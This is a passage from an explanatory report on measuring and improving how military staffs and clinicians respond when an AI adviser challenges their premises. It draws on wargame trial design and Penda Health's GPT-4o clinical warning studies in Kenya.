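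teams in each arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

An "arm" is the set of teams that receive one version of the message, so the comparison needs 320 teams. With five people per team, that is 1,600 players. The November exercise at the staff college had two teams with AI, so reaching 320 teams would take 160 exercises of that size.

The number refers to teams rather than people, because five players who argue over one decision produce one result. It includes only runs in which the premise is false and the adviser challenges it.

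With ten teams in each arm, the organisers would have only about one chance in ten of detecting the improvement. If they did detect it, they would overestimate it, because with so few teams a difference must be about 42 percentage points to reach statistical significance, nearly three times the real one. A headquarters could therefore adopt an expensive change because of one week of unusually favourable results.

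Detecting large effects takes far fewer teams. If a message raised acceptance from 55 to 85 per cent, about 33 teams in each arm would be enough. A small trial can therefore look for large improvements, but a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence against modest ones.

Showing that the new message does no harm is harder still. Suppose leaders accept 30 per cent of wrong challenges with either message. Ruling out a rise of 10 percentage points would take about 260 wrong challenges in each arm, even with a less demanding one-sided test. A study that has room for only correct challenges would miss such a rise.

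### Cheaper designs

Several designs need fewer teams, but they are less realistic or give less certain results. The table shows how many teams or people each would need to detect the same rise from 55 to 70 per cent.

| Design | Number needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Each team faces one correct challenge** | 320 teams | Expensive |
| **Each team faces four correct challenges with one message** | About 130 teams | Players learn to expect challenges |
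| **Each team faces one correct challenge with each message** | About 165 teams, or fewer if teams respond consistently | The first case affects the second |
| **Individuals play instead of teams** | 320 people | Shows nothing about how staff pass on or block a challenge |

The second row assumes a weak correlation of 0.2 between a team's responses to different cases. If the correlation were 0.5, the design would need about 200 teams. Both designs with repeated cases should include wrong challenges and uneventful periods, and the third design should vary which message comes first.

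The organisers can also test two features on the same teams. They could divide 320 teams into four groups of 80, so that half of all the teams get a new message and half, chosen independently, have to reply. Each comparison still has 160 teams on each side. This works well if the message has much the same effect whether or not teams have to reply, but checking this would take many more teams.

Measuring players' belief in the premise as a probability can save money, because a probability carries more information than a yes-or-no decision and the test can therefore use fewer players. If players' doubt after the challenge has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 10 points takes about 98 players in each arm. But a player who reports more doubt may still launch the strike, so measuring belief can help choose which messages to test further, though it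 can't replace the record of actions.

A sensible programme would first test several messages on individuals at computers, which is cheap, and then test the best one or two on teams of officers. Staff colleges would suit the team tests, since the Army's staff college already runs parallel groups through the same kind of planning exercise. Several colleges could add one agreed case to exercises they had already planned and pool the results over a few years. They would need several versions of the case, because students talk and the second group might already know about the transformer.

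Language models could play the teams in rehearsals to find flaws in the scenario. Their results shouldn't count towards the 320, because simulated teams didn't always act like human teams in the game by Lamparth and colleagues.

### Whether players behave as they would in a real crisis

Players expect surprises in a wargame, so when an AI disputes the premise, they may decide that the organisers planted the challenge for a reason and accept it more readily than they would at work. This guess is less useful to them if some runs include wrong challenges and others include none. The organisers can also ask players afterwards whether they suspected a trick, and check whether those who did responded differently.

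Games also can't reproduce all the pressure against backing down in public. Organisers can recreate some of the embarrassment by having the player phone an experienced diplomat who plays the ally, then call back to withdraw the claim, but they can't recreate the fear of losing a city or an election. CSIS used fictional countries to keep players' views of real states out of the results, but those views are part of what makes a real premise hard to give up.

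A game can still change serious people's minds afterwards. The American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear war in 1983, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) says that it shocked the participants and contributed to a shift away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. This doesn't show that players decide as they would in office.

The difference in acceptance rates between two messages is probably more reliable than either rate alone. Even if players accept challenges too readily whatever the wording, the message that works better in the game may still work better in a real crisis. But if players accept 95 per cent of correct challenges with both messages, the game is too easy to reveal a difference. The organisers should then make the false premise more convincing or the orders harder to reverse, and repeat the comparison.

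The players' seniority also matters. Students may find it easier than ministers to admit a mistake, or harder because their instructors are watching. A few games with former ministers and retired commanders can't measure a 15-point improvement, but they can reveal practical failures, such as a leader who hands every screen to an aide and never sees the challenge.

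## Tracking and raising the response once the system is in use

A wargame lasts a few days, and its players know that someone is watching. In daily use, a staff can drift into ignoring its adviser or obeying it, and nobody will notice unless someone tracks how the staff responds. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tracked how its clinicians responded to warnings from a language model. They ignored many good warnings at first and heeded more of them later. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They may see five or six patients an hour.

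### Advice on request

In February 2024, Penda added a button called AI Consult to its patient records. Clinicians who wanted a second opinion could click it to have GPT-4o comment on the notes. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 consultations over the next eight months. Use rose from 4 to 47 per cent, but clinicians clicked the button in only 21.7 per cent of consultations overall. According to the evaluation, overconfident people will underuse a tool that responds only when asked.

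Clinicians who did ask often changed nothing. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 of these consultations. Clinicians acted on 22 per cent of the advice that could have reduced a risk to the patient and 58 per cent of the advice that could have caused harm. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 0.4, where 1 would mean they acted on good and bad advice equally often.

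The clinicians' judgement was probably better than this gap suggests. When the researchers re-examined the most serious harmful cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. A clinician "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas the helpful advice usually required a change of plan. The gap may therefore show that people accept agreement more readily than criticism, the same difficulty a leader has when challenged.

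### The traffic light

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that reads the notes in the background without being asked. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

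- **Green** means no concern, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician has to read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then go ahead without changing anything.

A warning of this kind can challenge a user's premise. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

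### Fixing the timing, threshold and delay

Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda then moved the check to the end of each part of the record, so that the warning came before that conversation. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write as they went. The prime minister's staff would have the same problem if they logged her premise only after she had briefed the allies.

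The threshold needed several adjustments. Early versions turned red whenever the notes lacked some detail of the patient's history, which would have meant changing how Penda's clinicians work. The model also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Penda fixed these problems by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of what deserved each colour. Penda kept the red alert for missing vital signs, because a diagnosis without them is unsafe.

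The green tick was added late, and until then clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. An AI adviser in a headquarters needs an equivalent signal, so that a blank screen can't mean both "no objection" and "still working".

As more clinicians used the tool at once, its replies slowed and arrived too late to matter, a fault that appeared only in live use. Penda's staff discovered this by sitting with clinicians at every clinic, and engineers then cut the average reply time to under three seconds. Penda also valued speed over the better answers that slower reasoning models might have given.

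### The "left in red" measure

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and recording its colours but showing nothing. This let Penda see how often clinicians corrected the same kinds of problem without a warning.

It measured the response by the share of visits "left in red", meaning those where the model's final reply on any part of the notes was red. When a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and the colour normally changes, so a visit left in red is one where the clinician missed the warning, closed it without reading it or decided not to act on it.

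During the first month, February 2025, between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended in red in both groups. The warnings were making almost no difference, although Penda's reviewers thought most of them were good. From March, Penda added several measures:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic, whom Penda called peer champions, showed others how they used the tool and coached them every week.
- Clinical leaders presented real cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care.
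- Each clinician received a personal left-in-red rate and saw which tenth of the group it fell into. Many were surprised by their position.
- Managers publicly recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

By the end of the study in April, the rate had fallen to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the warnings and was still about 40 per cent among the rest. The share of visits that drew a red warning at the first check also fell in the group with the tool, from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them.

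Coaching did not reach some clinicians, which the average does not show. The best tenth cut the share of visits they left in red from 20 per cent to zero. The worst tenth slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged.

A low rate is useful only if red means something is wrong. To test this, the researchers asked 108 doctors who knew nothing about the tool to rate a sample of visits for errors.

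| Share of visits with an error in | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **History** | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| **Investigations** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours carried information for three of the four categories, but not for investigations, such as laboratory tests. Pressing clinicians to clear the investigation warnings would have wasted their time. A headquarters should make the same comparison for each kind of premise before asking anyone to respond to more challenges.

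### Why the causes cannot be separated

Because Penda assigned clinicians at random, the gap between 20 and 40 per cent is unlikely to come from differences in their patients or from the time of year. But everyone with the tool received the faster software, the better threshold, the champions, the coaching and the personal figures within a few weeks, and they also had more practice by March. No group received the repairs without the coaching, so it is unclear which of these a headquarters should copy first.

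Research on other clinical behaviour suggests that personal feedback alone didn't halve Penda's left-in-red rate. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* pooled six studies in which clinicians received figures on their own unnecessary treatments. The odds of such treatment fell by 18 per cent, with an uncertainty range from no effect to 33 per cent. An effect of that size would lower a left-in-red rate of 40 per cent to only about 35 per cent. Comparing clinicians with their colleagues may add something. *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting* describes a programme, built largely on such comparisons, that cut inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions by 14.9 percentage points at three American clinics.

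Over the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions had been 6 and 4 per cent. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the increase, but these figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain it.

OpenAI had an interest in a good result. It makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and employed seven of the 18 authors. Most of the others worked for Penda, which built the tool. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the company advised on the tool's development. Assignment was random and the raters did not know who had the tool, which limits how much these interests could have affected the findings, but an outside test was desirable.

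### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of patient outcomes. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. They added no incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial.

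Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 per cent of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 per cent. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent.

Reviewers who did not know which clinicians had the tool also found that clinicians with it were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed, for example because symptoms persisted or the patient needed emergency care, in 2.2 per cent of cases with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 45 per cent reduction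 to an 8 per cent increase.

The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, but NPR reports that detecting a more realistic effect would take about 139,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients need little treatment. A better decision about someone who would have recovered anyway doesn't show up in the outcomes.

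### What acceptance leaves out

The acceptance rate for these 1,000 warnings depends heavily on how acceptance is defined. Clinicians accepted 20 per cent of the warnings if only full compliance counts, and 77 per cent if partial compliance counts too. The family doctors judged the clinician's response justified for only 28 per cent of the warnings.

They found 716 responses unjustified, but the clinician had ignored the advice in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the unjustified cases, the clinician had done some or all of what the tool suggested. In the blackout, a prime minister who postpones the strike by two minutes without telephoning the substation has also partly accepted the challenge, but the delay gains her nothing. Her staff should record what she did, not just whether she accepted the challenge.

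An outcome measure can also mislead if a headquarters picks it because it is easy to collect. In the earlier Penda study, patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), presumably because they had got what they came for. An ally's satisfaction after a crisis would be a similarly poor guide to whether the premise was true.

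### Running the adviser silently first

A headquarters can begin by logging the adviser's challenges to premises without showing them to the decision-makers, as Penda did with its comparison group. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that silent trials have received less attention than development or formal clinical testing, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods vary widely and clear guidelines are lacking.

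*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists what to check while the system runs silently, including delays, gaps in its data and how often it receives a case it can't handle. Teams can also use the results to set the threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British researchers ran a tool for reading chest X-rays silently and used the findings to configure it.

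For the air force staff in the earlier example, a month of routine watches would cover about 3,600 premises, of which 72 would be false. If the adviser silently disputed 36 of the false ones, its hit rate would be 50 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 39 to 61 per cent. That interval is narrow enough to reveal a serious fault, provided someone later establishes which premises were false.

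Hiding the adviser's challenges can, however, keep staff from seeing a warning they need. One patient in Penda's comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden software had flagged several red warnings about the patient's heart and lungs, which might have helped if the clinician had seen them. A headquarters should therefore have an officer read the silent log as it is written, with authority to speak up when a challenge concerns an order that is hard to reverse. Before speaking up, the officer should record what the staff had decided, so that the case still counts in the results.

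A silent trial can't show how people will respond, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out about tools for pathologists. After the adviser goes live, the headquarters could keep it silent on a random selection of routine watches, with the same officer reading the log. If the staff correct as many false premises on those watches as on the others, the challenges aren't helping them correct more.

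### Reviewing accepted and rejected challenges

The log described earlier should record when the leader saw each challenge. During Penda's first month with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had generated several red warnings. Nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not always display the warnings.

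Accepted challenges need as much scrutiny as rejected ones, because a country that accepts a wrong challenge may stand down a defence it needs. Reviewers naturally turn to the rejected ones, as Penda did when it tracked visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. Someone outside the team that made the decision should review equal numbers of accepted and rejected challenges, using the evidence available at the time and without seeing the leader's reply. The sample should also include some premises that the adviser didn't challenge.

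A staff that tracks only rejections can make its decisions worse. If the air force used the strict threshold on routine watches, the adviser would issue about 320 challenges over three months, 108 of them correct. The table counts a challenge as left standing if the staff kept their premise. The losses are the same as before, 10 units for acting on a false premise and 4 for pausing on a true one.

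| | Correct challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Left standing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any coaching** | 65 of 108 | 64 of 212 | 60% | 686 |
| **After coaching in how to check a challenge** | 90 of 108 | 60 of 212 | 53% | 420 |
| **After pressure to leave fewer challenges standing** | 98 of 108 | 152 of 212 | 22% | 708 |

The rate falls most in the last row, by about as much as Penda's did, but the staff do slightly more damage than they did before coaching. Penda could reasonably push its rate down because about nine in ten of its red warnings gave sound advice. On a routine watch, only about a third of the adviser's challenges are correct.

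A safer target is the share of challenges that the staff responded to by changing the order or making an independent check, such as the call to the duty engineer. An officer who makes the call and rightly keeps his premise then scores as well as one who rightly abandons it. Checks take time, so the target should apply only to challenges about orders where a mistake would have serious consequences.

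### Coaching without encouraging gaming

Any target gives people a reason to improve the number instead of the decision. Penda's software assessed only the notes, so a clinician could clear a red warning by writing more. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the extra length was better record-keeping. But GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed 21.5 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, while doctors' ratings showed 12.7 per cent fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model.

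Officers could clear a challenge in the same way, by rewording the premise. If they change "the neighbour attacked the grid" to "the grid suffered a serious disruption", the adviser has nothing left to dispute, but the strike order still stands. A challenge should therefore stay open until the order changes or a check resolves it. Reviewers should work from the raw evidence and not rely solely on a second language model to judge whether the staff have improved.

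Penda's figures for individual clinicians would be hard to reproduce for air force officers. Each Penda clinician with the tool contributed about 400 visits, enough to place most of them in the right part of the ranking. If 20 officers share 320 challenges over three months, each handles 16, of which five or six are correct. With so few cases, an officer who accepts three of the correct challenges may be no worse than one who accepts five. It would be fairer to discuss individual cases with each officer and publish rates only for the whole staff.

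Peer champions should transfer more easily. A respected duty officer could describe one challenge she nearly dismissed and one she was right to reject. Telling only the first kind of story, as Penda's training sessions seem to have done, would teach colleagues to defer to the AI. Officers who close every challenge unread need a private conversation, since general encouragement did little for Penda's least responsive clinicians.

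This work has to continue. Penda's improvement took seven weeks, and the randomised trial that began days later did not report the left-in-red rate, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasted. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* explains that gains from training can decay because clinicians without performance data can't tell whether their performance has slipped. Military staff, including the champions, also change posts every few years.

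The adviser also changes as developers update its model. Agweyu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of the kind that regulators require for new drugs. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI systems, so a headquarters has no proven routine to copy. The headquarters could run each new version alongside the old one, without showing users the new version's output, and switch only when the new version has done at least as well on the same premises.

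### When real crises are rare

Penda's clinics record over a thousand visits a day, while a government may go years without a crisis. Suppose a crisis lasts three days, or nine watches. The better adviser would send the commander about 17 challenges, of which nine would be correct. If he accepts five of those nine, his underlying rate of accepting correct challenges could be anywhere from about 27 to 81 per cent. That range is too wide to tell whether two years of coaching had made any difference, even with a perfect log.

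Routine watches provide more cases, but a good monthly report on them is weak evidence of how the prime minister would respond at 02:18. The staff may handle disputes about a faulty radar very well because nothing depends on them, and then dismiss a challenge once they have called up the reserves. The adviser may also be right less often before an attack than on a quiet night, because an enemy then has far more reason to deceive it.

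Between crises, a headquarters can track whether each step still works. It can check how long a challenge takes to reach the right screen, whether the deputy picks it up when the leader is busy, and whether anyone answers the telephone at the substation at two in the morning. Exercises can supply hard cases that don't come up in real life. Small incidents, such as a stray aircraft that turns out to be a lost airliner, deserve a full review even when they end harmlessly, because they are the closest most staffs will come to a real crisis.

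After a real crisis, the review should begin within days, before people's memories adjust to the outcome. One dramatic success or failure should not decide whether the adviser stays. Any system would look indispensable after a correct challenge that prevented a war, and a programme that had been right far more often than the staff it advised could be ended because one wrong challenge delayed a defence.
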